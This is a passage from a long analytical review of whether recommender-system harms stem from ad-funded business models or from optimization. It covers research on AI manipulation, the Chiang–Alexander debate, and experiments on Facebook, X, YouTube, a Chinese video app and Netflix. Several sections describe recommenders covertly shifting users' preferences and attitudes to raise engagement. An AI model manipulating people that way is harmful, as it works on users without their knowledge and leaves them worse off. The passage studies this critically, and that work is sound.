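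**Lengthening the horizon** is probably the cleanest of the four tests, since the company could keep the same ads, metric and even model. In the ten-recommendation example, planning over two steps was enough. Similarly, when Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop in their cooperation game with one that added up rewards over a set number of rounds, the learners sacrificed immediate reward only when that number was greater than one. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a metric specifies only the goal, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means.

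Even here, a null result might mean only that another condition was missing, such as videos that can change people.

**Improving the model.** *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023), a paper by economists, supports the prediction that better models mean more influence. In the paper, platforms can manipulate people because they have learned things about people's preferences that the people themselves don't know. One example is a streaming platform that estimates which videos are most addictive for each type of viewer. This advantage grows with better data and models and doesn't require advertising. Influence may not rise steadily as models improve, though, because in the simulated news service the outer loop increased the shift only among the more accurate recommenders.

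A better model also gets better at finding tastes that people already have, so researchers would need to measure preferences separately from viewing.

Outsiders can't run most of these experiments. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares studies that use real or simulated systems and real or simulated users. It rates tests of deployed systems on real people as the most realistic but very difficult, because they need access to the system, many participants, a long time and a baseline. A platform could run these tests much more easily, but it would risk its reputation by publishing proof that it had manipulated people.

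### Cause and blame

A lack of intent does not clear a company of blame for harm its recommender causes, and the company's guilt does not prove that its business model caused the harm, though people often argue as if both were true.

Suppose the managers of a video app choose watch time as the metric. Engineers then lengthen the training horizon to reduce clickbait, and the system learns to draw people like Dana into survivalism. No one wanted this, but the choices of metric and horizon are both causes of it, because different choices might have prevented it. The optimizer is also a cause, but "the algorithm did it" describes only the last step in a process that people at the company set up.

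Blame depends on other facts, such as what the managers knew, what they could have found out, and how difficult or expensive it would have been to prevent the harm. If they had no reason to suspect a problem in January, they may deserve little blame for the first few months. If a test in March shows that the system is changing what people want and the managers keep it running, any further change can't reasonably be called an accident.

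The law often makes a similar distinction. Negligence means a lack of reasonable care, so a company can be negligent without meaning to hurt anyone. The jury in the Los Angeles case also found malice, so the verdict isn't a pure example. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accused the companies of hooking KGM intentionally. But because a harm can have several substantial factors, a jury can hold a company responsible without deciding between advertising and optimization.

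The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues helps to sort out the system's part in all this. It examines four components that definitions of manipulation use:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in some way would raise the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. This says nothing about whether it has a mind.
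- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, and a language model could pick up manipulative habits by imitating its training data. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a large share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

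Intent is the hardest to determine. Under one definition the paper discusses, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The long-horizon learner in the ten-recommendation example could have shown item A, can observe the later clicks, and benefits from them. But it is doubtful that the learner foresees anything, since it may have learned only that showing B early is correlated with more clicks.

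Another test is whether a system adapts when its actions affect people differently. The simulated recommender that polarized partisans seems to pass, because it left the centrist alone when it had no way to polarize them.

Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion. If the app steers Dana toward practical skills with her knowledge and consent, it is persuading her, but if she doesn't know, it may be manipulating her. Most users have little idea how their feeds work, so many recommenders may already be covert in this sense. People will disagree about both the baseline for judging harm and the values behind it. Some covert influence may even be beneficial, such as making organ donation the default on a form, which greatly increases registrations.

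All four components describe the system and the user, not the managers. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system's "intent" does not absolve its designers. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that people can manipulate others without knowing it if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Managers who set a target for watch time and never checked how the system was reaching it would fit that description well.

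Laws differ on whether manipulation has to be intentional. In financial markets, according to the paper, US rules require intent, while UK rules don't. A trading algorithm that nobody designed to manipulate prices could therefore break UK rules but not US ones. Most US law on deceptive trade doesn't require intent, but courts still treat it as important evidence. For recommenders, a rule that required proof of intent would probably miss the cases that the optimization explanation describes.

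### Where the two camps agree

People on both sides borrow each other's arguments. Harris often gives the business-model explanation in its plainest form. In The Jordan Harbinger Show's *Reclaiming Our Future with Humane Technology*, he says people are worth more when they are addicted, outraged and misinformed, as long as they are worth more as the product than as the customer. But he told Wiblin that "the machines profit by making human beings more and more predictable", which is close to Russell's argument about click maximizers. In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called the algorithms in *The Social Dilemma* "a different kind of AI".

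Safety researchers, in turn, borrow arguments about profit from critics of the industry. Carroll and colleagues suspect that when companies repeatedly retrain myopic systems, they might favor whichever manipulative strategies raise profits most. They also warn that executives may cut funding for research that threatens revenue. Their proposed remedies include outside audits and more democratic control of the systems, which many critics of the industry would support.

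The two sides typically disagree about emphasis. Harris wants to change how companies earn money, while safety researchers mostly work on how systems learn. Each side could accept the other's weak claim and keep its own.

### The company as an optimizer

The explanations can be combined by treating the company itself as an optimizer whose proxy is profit. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes this comparison to criticize the industry in his 2017 BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He starts from Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave this way, since they pursue growth and market share and ignore the damage.

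Such an AI lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He says corporations lack it too. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. His main example is Facebook, whose goal he takes to be showing people ads. He asks why it doesn't sell a version without them. (Meta began to do so in Europe in 2023.)

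Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligent AI is sincere but doesn't reflect a real threat. He thinks Silicon Valley has imagined a dangerous AI that resembles Silicon Valley itself.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agrees that companies and advanced AI systems are both non-human optimizers, and adds evolution and electoral politics to the list, but he does not accept the conclusion drawn from the comparison. He writes that the people who make up Facebook know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

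Alexander objects that resembling something real doesn't make a thing imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that is no reason to think nobody will build one. He also points out that the worry about AI came largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

Some commenters on Alexander's post replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and had no need to disprove the danger from AI. That fairly describes the essay's main subject, but Chiang does dismiss the threat, and Alexander is right that the comparison gives him no grounds to do so. If anything, the comparison is a reason to take the threat seriously, because if an organization full of decent people can pursue a bad proxy for years, a machine with no people in it might do so more consistently.

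Two levels of selection shape recommenders. Training selects behavior that raises a metric, and the company selects metrics, time horizons and models that raise profit. A company that sells advertising will tend to keep the version of its feed that brings in the most ad revenue, while a subscription company will tend to keep the version that brings in the most renewals. Either company could end up keeping a version that changes what its users want. So blaming profit in general, as Chiang does, gives less reason than blaming advertising to expect that subscriptions would solve the problem.

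The comparison is limited because companies are slower and much less single-minded than a training algorithm. Unlike a ranking model, a company contains people who can object to its objective, as some of Meta's staff did. Companies also face lawsuits and regulators, and their managers sometimes accept lower profits.

Calling both the company and its recommender optimizers doesn't settle which level matters more. Chiang later said in a podcast interview that technology and capitalism are so intertwined that "it's hard to distinguish the two", according to NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. The two are hard to distinguish in most feeds people use, but an experiment could separate them. A company could train a set of myopic recommenders in the same way for two groups of users. In one group it would keep the versions that earned the most, and in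 the other it would pick versions at random. If preferences shifted further in the first group after many rounds of selection, the company's selection would be part of the cause, even though no model had learned to plan ahead.

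## Experiments on advertising-funded feeds

Researchers outside the platforms have changed what volunteers see on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, and on a replica of YouTube, though they can't choose which models a company keeps. These experiments can show whether feeds change people at all, and what happens when the ranking changes while the platform still earns its money from advertising. They can't show what a service without advertising would do. Most of the researchers measured political attitudes, which are only a rough guide to preferences because they can also change with people's beliefs.

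### Switching the algorithm off and on

The simplest comparison is between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A chronological feed can carry as many ads, but it does almost no optimizing. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the two on Facebook and Instagram, with more than 20,000 users on each platform. For three months around the 2020 US election, some users got the chronological feed and others kept their usual algorithmic feed.

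People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet they did not differ significantly from the other users in political knowledge, polarization on particular issues, or affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party and its supporters.

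A companion experiment on Facebook had a similar result. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

These results count against the optimization explanation, at least for politics over a few months, because people with a much weaker optimizer ended up with the same attitudes as the other group. They don't support the business-model explanation much. Both groups used a service that sells advertising, so comparing them would not reveal any change that advertising caused in both.

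The null results may also be due to an algorithm changing people when they first use it, with the change remaining after they switch it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. This design tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

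| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

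(Effects are in percentage points. All those in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are.)

Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people's answers about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is small compared with how much people typically differ from one another. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change in either experiment.

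The accounts that people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that a purely chronological feed would have shown these people 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off would therefore keep seeing much of what it had introduced.

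If this is right, the Facebook and Instagram experiments tested whether a few months away from the algorithm undo its effects, not whether it had any. But the effect of switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed, and the results could also be explained by such people reacting differently to new content. Adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics did not change the result, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

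The experiment is good evidence that a stronger optimizer can shift attitudes while a service's funding stays the same, but weaker evidence that it can shift preferences. The ranking of policy priorities comes closest to measuring preferences, since it concerns what people think the government should care about. However, the effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, who were probably more open to conservative messages to begin with, so the algorithm may have found a leaning they already had.

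It is also unclear why the algorithm favored conservative posts. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months by then, and the researchers say the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite a study that found the algorithm already favored right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. The owner could have chosen this tilt, or training on engagement could have produced it without anyone intending it.

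### Changing which posts people see

Switching off an algorithm changes many things at once. Other researchers have kept a recommender in place and altered only the mix of content.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site the researchers built to look like YouTube. In three of these, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube and rearranged them so that some people got three videos on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the opposite side, while others got two of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

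The slanted lists changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced lists. Random clicking would have produced about the same difference, so the change may reflect only which videos were on offer. Attitudes barely changed, and the few significant effects on policy views were no larger than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, watching a sequence of increasingly extreme videos also had no substantial effect on attitudes.

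The measurements were sensitive enough to detect persuasion. Among moderates, the estimated effect of the choice of first video was two or three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. A single video could change opinions somewhat, but more slanted recommendations about what to watch next added little.

This experiment is a useful check on claims that YouTube radicalizes people in large numbers. It provides less evidence about optimization, because the slanted list followed a fixed rule and no system was learning which videos would change a particular viewer.

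Hostile posts may have more effect than one-sided ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024 (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts further down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

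People who saw fewer of the posts ended up a little over two degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with an unaltered feed. Those who saw more ended up a little over two degrees colder than their own comparison group. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a ranking can apparently shift people's feelings without their knowledge.

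Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, compared the size of the shift to three years of change in the United States, according to Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure whether the feelings lasted beyond that.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down. Another added news from a politically varied set of reliable outlets.

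On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Affective polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect was significant only at the usual 5% level, so on its own it would be fairly weak evidence. But all five alternatives reduced polarization, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The alternatives had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

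The effects on usage were small and mixed. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in two groups, one that got extra news and one that got posts challenging political stereotypes. Those two rankings replaced or diluted posts that people may have valued.

Attitudes changed in these experiments while the services were still funded by advertising, so the source of revenue can't be all that matters. Most critics would make the weaker claim that advertising leads companies to choose rankings that hold attention. The result on X fits poorly with that claim too. If X's ranking already held people for as long as possible, outsiders with a browser extension shouldn't have been able to increase the time people spent there. X may have had other goals, or its engineers may not have found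 the best ranking.

### Facebook's turn to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed for all users. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, over passive reading and viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company sold advertising as before.

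Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* described the new formula in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), drawing on documents that Frances Haugen leaked. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Ten substantial comments in an argument thus counted as much as 300 likes.

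Facebook's own researchers warned that the new ranking was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news. Publishers and political parties had noticed that outrage brought comments and reshares, and they adapted their posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. In 2020, Facebook removed part of the boost for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if doing so would noticeably reduce the "meaningful social interactions" metric.

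In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of *The Washington Post* traced how Facebook changed the weight it gave the angry emoji. Facebook at first counted the emoji five times as much as a like. Its data scientists found that posts attracting the emoji were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. The company reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and, according to an internal document, their activity on Facebook was unaffected.

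This history fits the optimization explanation well. Managers chose a metric that sounded good for users and expected it to reduce viewing time. Conflict then scored well on the metric because it produces comments.

The managers' response to the warnings fits the business-model explanation better, although the memo shows Zuckerberg protecting a metric and doesn't mention advertising revenue. The angry emoji is some evidence against critics' view that profit required the harm, because Facebook could apparently have dropped that part of the formula years earlier with little or no loss.

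None of this shows that readers' preferences changed. The documents describe what people posted and what the feed promoted, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. The new formula applied to everyone, so there was no comparison group.

### What people click and what they say they want

Comments are a poor proxy for what users value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* measured how poor engagement signals are on Twitter by surveying 806 users in February 2023. Each user rated the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed.

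The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24) than those in a chronological feed. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the political tweets it chose. Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political choices lower (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

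The researchers then sorted the same tweets by what each user had said they wanted. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. It removed attacks on the user's own side and left about as many attacks on the other side. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore serve their current preferences better while giving them less reason to reconsider them. The pool contained only about 20 tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, so a full catalog might offer civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

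Unlike the studies of political attitudes, this one surveyed people about what they wanted to see. It did so only once, so it shows a gap between preferences and the metric but can't show whether preferences changed. The gap would exist however the ranking was funded, although a company that sells ads has an extra reason to tolerate it.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022, last revised May 2026), used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the three platforms and saw fewer ads, but they spent more time on social media that the extension didn't cover.

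In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, which increased their engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add in the 2025 version that higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare for users. People may open an ugly argument to see what is going on and be no better off for reading it.

Of the field evidence, this experiment most directly supports the link between advertising and harmful content, because hiding toxic posts reduced the number of ads people saw. It also supports Harris's point about competition, since users spent some of their time elsewhere. But it measured engagement and what people posted, not whether they wanted different things afterwards. Toxic posts would also increase viewing time on a subscription service that ranked by it, though the service wouldn't lose ad sales by hiding them.

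The result seems to conflict with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues and with the longer experiment on X, where less hostility didn't reduce engagement. The methods may explain part of the difference, since Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid posts altogether, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension only moved them down. The definitions of hostility also differ, since an insult about football is toxic but not antidemocratic. Whether a platform loses money by reducing hostility probably depends on which posts it demotes and what it shows instead.

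### A bedtime campaign that increased viewing

Changing the content of a feed can also change what the recommender learns. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, the company asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one of the videos.

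The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, people in the boosted group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Fewer than one in five of them had received a reminder. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. They argue that the system had rarely chosen celebrity videos for some users, so it had little evidence of whether they would like them, and that the campaign supplied this evidence, which changed later recommendations. The share of games in people's feeds rose by about 4% (from 3.9% of all videos to 4.1%), while the shares of books and news fell. Categories that celebrity fans already tended to see gained the most. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

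The effect on usage is convincing because the groups were large and randomly chosen, but the explanation for it is less certain. The researchers estimate that people who received a reminder because of the boost used the app 93% more at night that week, which is a surprisingly large effect for a single video of under 30 seconds. If a hidden taste for celebrities were responsible, celebrity content's share of the feed should also have grown a good deal afterwards, but it rose by only 0.6%. The researchers couldn't observe the model, so they inferred what it had learned from changes in the feed.

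Habit may also have played a part. In the last weeks of the study, night use was still higher but total use was not measurably higher anymore, which suggests that some viewing had moved from day to night. Luo and colleagues consider habit an unlikely explanation because it wouldn't account for the changes across categories, but it could still account for some of the late-night viewing.

Whatever the exact mechanism, the company said it wanted people to sleep and its app kept them up. The company had not changed the goal of its ranking, which still depended on predicted viewing, likes and shares. A system with that goal can use people's responses to a bedtime message to keep them watching, as one would expect if the optimization explanation is right. But the company had good reasons to keep that goal, because its income from ads, gifts that viewers send to live-streamers, and sales of products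 in videos depends on people using the app.

The study measured only engagement. The researchers say the recommender discovered what people already liked, which would mean it did not change their tastes.

### What short experiments can miss

The longest of these experiments changed people's feeds for six months, and the YouTube sessions lasted less than half an hour. Preferences may change too slowly to show up in that time. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' feelings toward their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. Even if recommenders caused all of that growth in recent years, three months without them would prevent a change of only 0.15 degrees. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues could not have detected that, because its margin of error was about two degrees.

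Small effects don't necessarily build up. If a week of hostile posts made people two degrees colder and every further week did the same, they would reach the bottom of the scale within a year, so either most of the effect fades or it stops growing. Six months may be long enough to tell which, at least for some attitudes. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users adjust to changes in a platform within about three months, and suspect they measured a stable effect. But that evidence is about how people use a service, and values may take longer to settle.

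Many participants had also used the platforms for years before a study began. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might already have had most of its effect on them, in which case switching it off would change little and the algorithm would look harmless. Removing people from a platform altogether is a stronger test. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. That result can't be attributed to the recommender alone, because those people also lost their friends' posts, the ads and the habit of checking.

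A randomized experiment compares groups of users, so it can't detect a change that affects all the groups equally. Suppose engagement-based ranking makes each user one point more hostile through their own feed, and another four points more hostile by encouraging everyone to write angrier posts. A user who switches to a chronological feed avoids the first effect but still sees the angrier posts. The experiment would find a difference of one point, although the ranking had raised hostility by five.

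The Polish party's posts are an example of how this could happen, because its followers would have seen the negative posts in any kind of feed. The toxicity experiment is another example, because people who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it. That would have improved other users' feeds if the change had applied to everybody. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better across a whole platform for this reason. That is plausible but untested, and users and politicians might find ways to exploit a new ranking, as they did in 2018.

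Shared training data can also hide effects. On the Chinese platform, the same recommender learned from both groups, so what it learned from people who saw the reminders could have influenced everyone else's feed. The campaign's true effect may therefore be larger than the measured one.

**Effects on a few people.** A small average change can include a large change in a few people. If a feed made 2% of its users 20 degrees more hostile and left the rest alone, the average would rise by 0.4 degrees, and most of these studies would not have detected it. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, susceptible groups. Calum, the young man in the BBC's report, could be right about himself even if the typical adult volunteer hardly changes.

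Finally, a study can detect only the kinds of change it measures. Feelings about political parties are convenient to measure because researchers have tracked them for decades, but a feed could shift Dana's interest from cooking to survivalism without changing them. To detect that shift, researchers would have to test people's choices away from the platform before the experiment and again months afterwards, which none of these studies did.

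## Optimizers that do not depend on advertising

The experiments on Facebook, X and other feeds did not change how those services were funded. Services funded by subscriptions, purchases or investors come closer to a test of the two explanations, because the strong forms of those explanations predict different results when such a service has a strong optimizer.

### Netflix's revenue and its metric

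Netflix sold no advertising until 2022, when it turned to ads after losing subscribers for the first time in over a decade. Ads still bring in a small share of its revenue. The company expects total revenue of $51 billion to $51.4 billion in 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Netflix Q2 Revenue Climbs 13% to $12.6 Billion, Driven by Advertising, Pricing*) and forecasts that $2.7 billion of it, or about 5%, will come from ads (Manfredi, 2026, *$300 Million Short*). But many viewers now see ads. The ad-supported plan passed 250 million monthly users in May and accounted for 60% of sign-ups in the 12 markets that offer it.

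Advertising has also given Netflix a new reason to want frequent viewing. Experts told Manfredi that the company needs to make its programming a "stronger daily habit" if it wants ad revenue to recover. Netflix's years before 2022 would therefore be a better test of optimization without advertising, but most of the published evidence is newer.

Netflix was already trying to bring viewers back when its revenue came from subscriptions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company tested changes to its recommender for their effect on retention and medium-term engagement. Retention is a natural goal for a subscription business because subscribers who stay keep paying.

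Retention is hard to train on because cancellations come late and have many causes. Netflix's engineers call it their "north star" but train the system on a proxy, as Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*. The proxy combines signals such as whether a member played a show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Some of these signals take weeks to arrive, so another model predicts the missing ones from what the member has done so far.

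The proxy can fail as Goodhart's law predicts. Pan and colleagues warn that pushing too hard for plays promotes clickbait. They also report that Netflix often builds a model that scores better on past data but fails to improve long-term satisfaction, or even lowers it, in a live test. The engineers then revise the proxy and test again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of frequent correction, and Netflix has a commercial reason to do it, because dissatisfied members can cancel.

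Netflix's newest published ranker, which uses a large language model, follows the same approach. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) say in *GenRec* that a system trained only on raw viewing records might favor binge-watching over discovery. They therefore give extra weight to the kinds of plays that tend to bring members back, broaden what they watch or keep them engaged.

Each of these systems learns to rank for one visit at a time, but its reward contains information about what users do later. In the ten-recommendation example, a reward model could learn from old records that people who watch item B go on to click more. The ranker would then favor B without planning ahead. The rewards that Li and colleagues describe don't distinguish between people who come back because they enjoyed a show and people who come back because it changed what they want.

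Netflix can also detect very small gains. In a four-week test on about 10% of its traffic, the new ranker improved the company's core metric by a statistically significant 0.006%. A ranker could therefore win such a test by changing people's tastes only slightly.

### What a better recommender did to viewing

An experiment at Netflix nearly isolates the effect of improving the model while keeping everything else the same. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compare two groups drawn from 8.5 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other got every improvement as Netflix released it, including new model designs, better training data and different weights on plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. All the researchers worked at Netflix at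 the time.

| Outcome | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations on a few titles | −5.7% |
| Concentration of viewing on a few titles | −1.2% |

The percentages are small because they reflect only two months of work on a system that Netflix has been improving for two decades. People watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and 0.37% of that is about 360 million hours.

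The improved system recommended fewer of the biggest hits and more moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which each viewer has a best title, and the system recommends hits when it has too little evidence to find that title. A better system needs less evidence, so viewers who would have been offered a hit they didn't care for, and watched nothing, now see something they like.

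The model assumes that the recommender finds viewers' tastes rather than changing them. Tastes are fixed from the start, and a recommendation only makes a title more likely to be chosen. That account is plausible, but the researchers measured plays, viewing time and ratings, all of which could also rise if the system had changed what people liked.

The drop in concentration doesn't prove that individual viewers' tastes stayed broad, either. Suppose everyone watches the same hit drama, and a recommender then leads half of them to watch only survivalist shows and the other half to watch only baking contests. Viewing across the service is now less concentrated, but each person's interests are as narrow as before. The rise in different titles per person is some evidence against this, but a person could also watch more titles by watching more survivalist series.

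The evidence on whether people were better off is mixed. They finished 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but positive ratings fell slightly as a share of what they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the improvements led people to start some extra titles they liked less than their usual choices, and conclude that average quality was about the same.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to separate the effect of a recommendation from the appeal of the title itself. In its simulations, Netflix's recommender beat random suggestions, a list of popular titles and an older algorithm, and it also increased the variety of what people watched, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*. Guy Aridor, who worked on the study, says in that article that varied viewing is strongly correlated with long-run satisfaction on other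 streaming services. If variety keeps people subscribed, a company that wants to retain its users has a reason to broaden their tastes. That would count against Russell's argument that optimizers gain by making people more predictable. However, the correlation may only mean that satisfied people explore more.

Netflix could make its experiment a good test of preference shift fairly cheaply by also surveying both groups about titles outside its catalog. Without such a measure, the experiment shows that a stronger optimizer raised engagement on a service that depends mostly on subscriptions, but not whether the optimizer changed what people wanted.

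### Autoplay and the lawsuits against Netflix

The best evidence that Netflix keeps people watching longer than they might choose comes from a study of autoplay, which needs no recommender when it plays the next episode of a series. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 regular American viewers in the summer of 2023. Half of them, chosen at random, turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They watched 21 fewer minutes a day than they otherwise would have, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter.

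For someone who watches two hours a day, the recommender improvements in the larger experiment would add less than half a minute a day. The comparison is slightly biased against the recommender, because one study removed a feature and the other measured two months of progress. Still, a countdown can greatly affect viewing time without learning anything about the viewer.

With autoplay off, people took about 24 seconds longer between videos, which may have given some of them time to decide to stop. This looks like the impulsive behavior in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and more like Dana's nightly habit than a change in her values. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience outweighed its drawbacks. The sample was small and excluded people who had already turned autoplay off.

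*Texas's Original Petition and Application for Temporary and Permanent Injunctions* (2026), filed against Netflix in May, alleges that the company designed its service to be addictive, turned autoplay on by default even for children, and profited through "retained subscriptions" and the sale of behavioral data. Texas wants Netflix to delete illegally collected data and pay up to $10,000 per violation, according to The Irish Times' *Texas accuses Netflix of spying on children* (2026). Netflix says the suit lacks merit and rests on inaccurate information (Scripps News' *Texas AG alleges Netflix spies on users, keeps them binge-watching*). Florida filed a similar suit in September, as Bryant (2026) reports in *Florida AG Sues Netflix for Data Tracking, Targeting Kids*. The filings alone don't show that a court has accepted these allegations.

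Some examples in Texas's petition against Netflix show that the company wanted long viewing sessions before it sold ads. In 2016, Netflix published a "Binge Scale" that ranked shows by how fast people got through them. A year later, it celebrated 8.4 million members who had finished a whole season within a day of its release. Texas argues that Netflix promised an escape from advertising, gathered data, and then became an advertising company. But if bingeing is a harm, advertising wasn't necessary for it. The petition contains no evidence about whether Netflix changed what people value.

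### Dating apps and games

Dating apps have a more awkward incentive than Netflix does, because users often cancel once the app succeeds in finding them a partner. An app that charges $30 a month and takes six months, on average, to find someone a partner earns $180 per customer. If a better algorithm cut the search to three months, the app would earn $90 per customer, and its revenue would fall unless happy couples brought in enough new customers.

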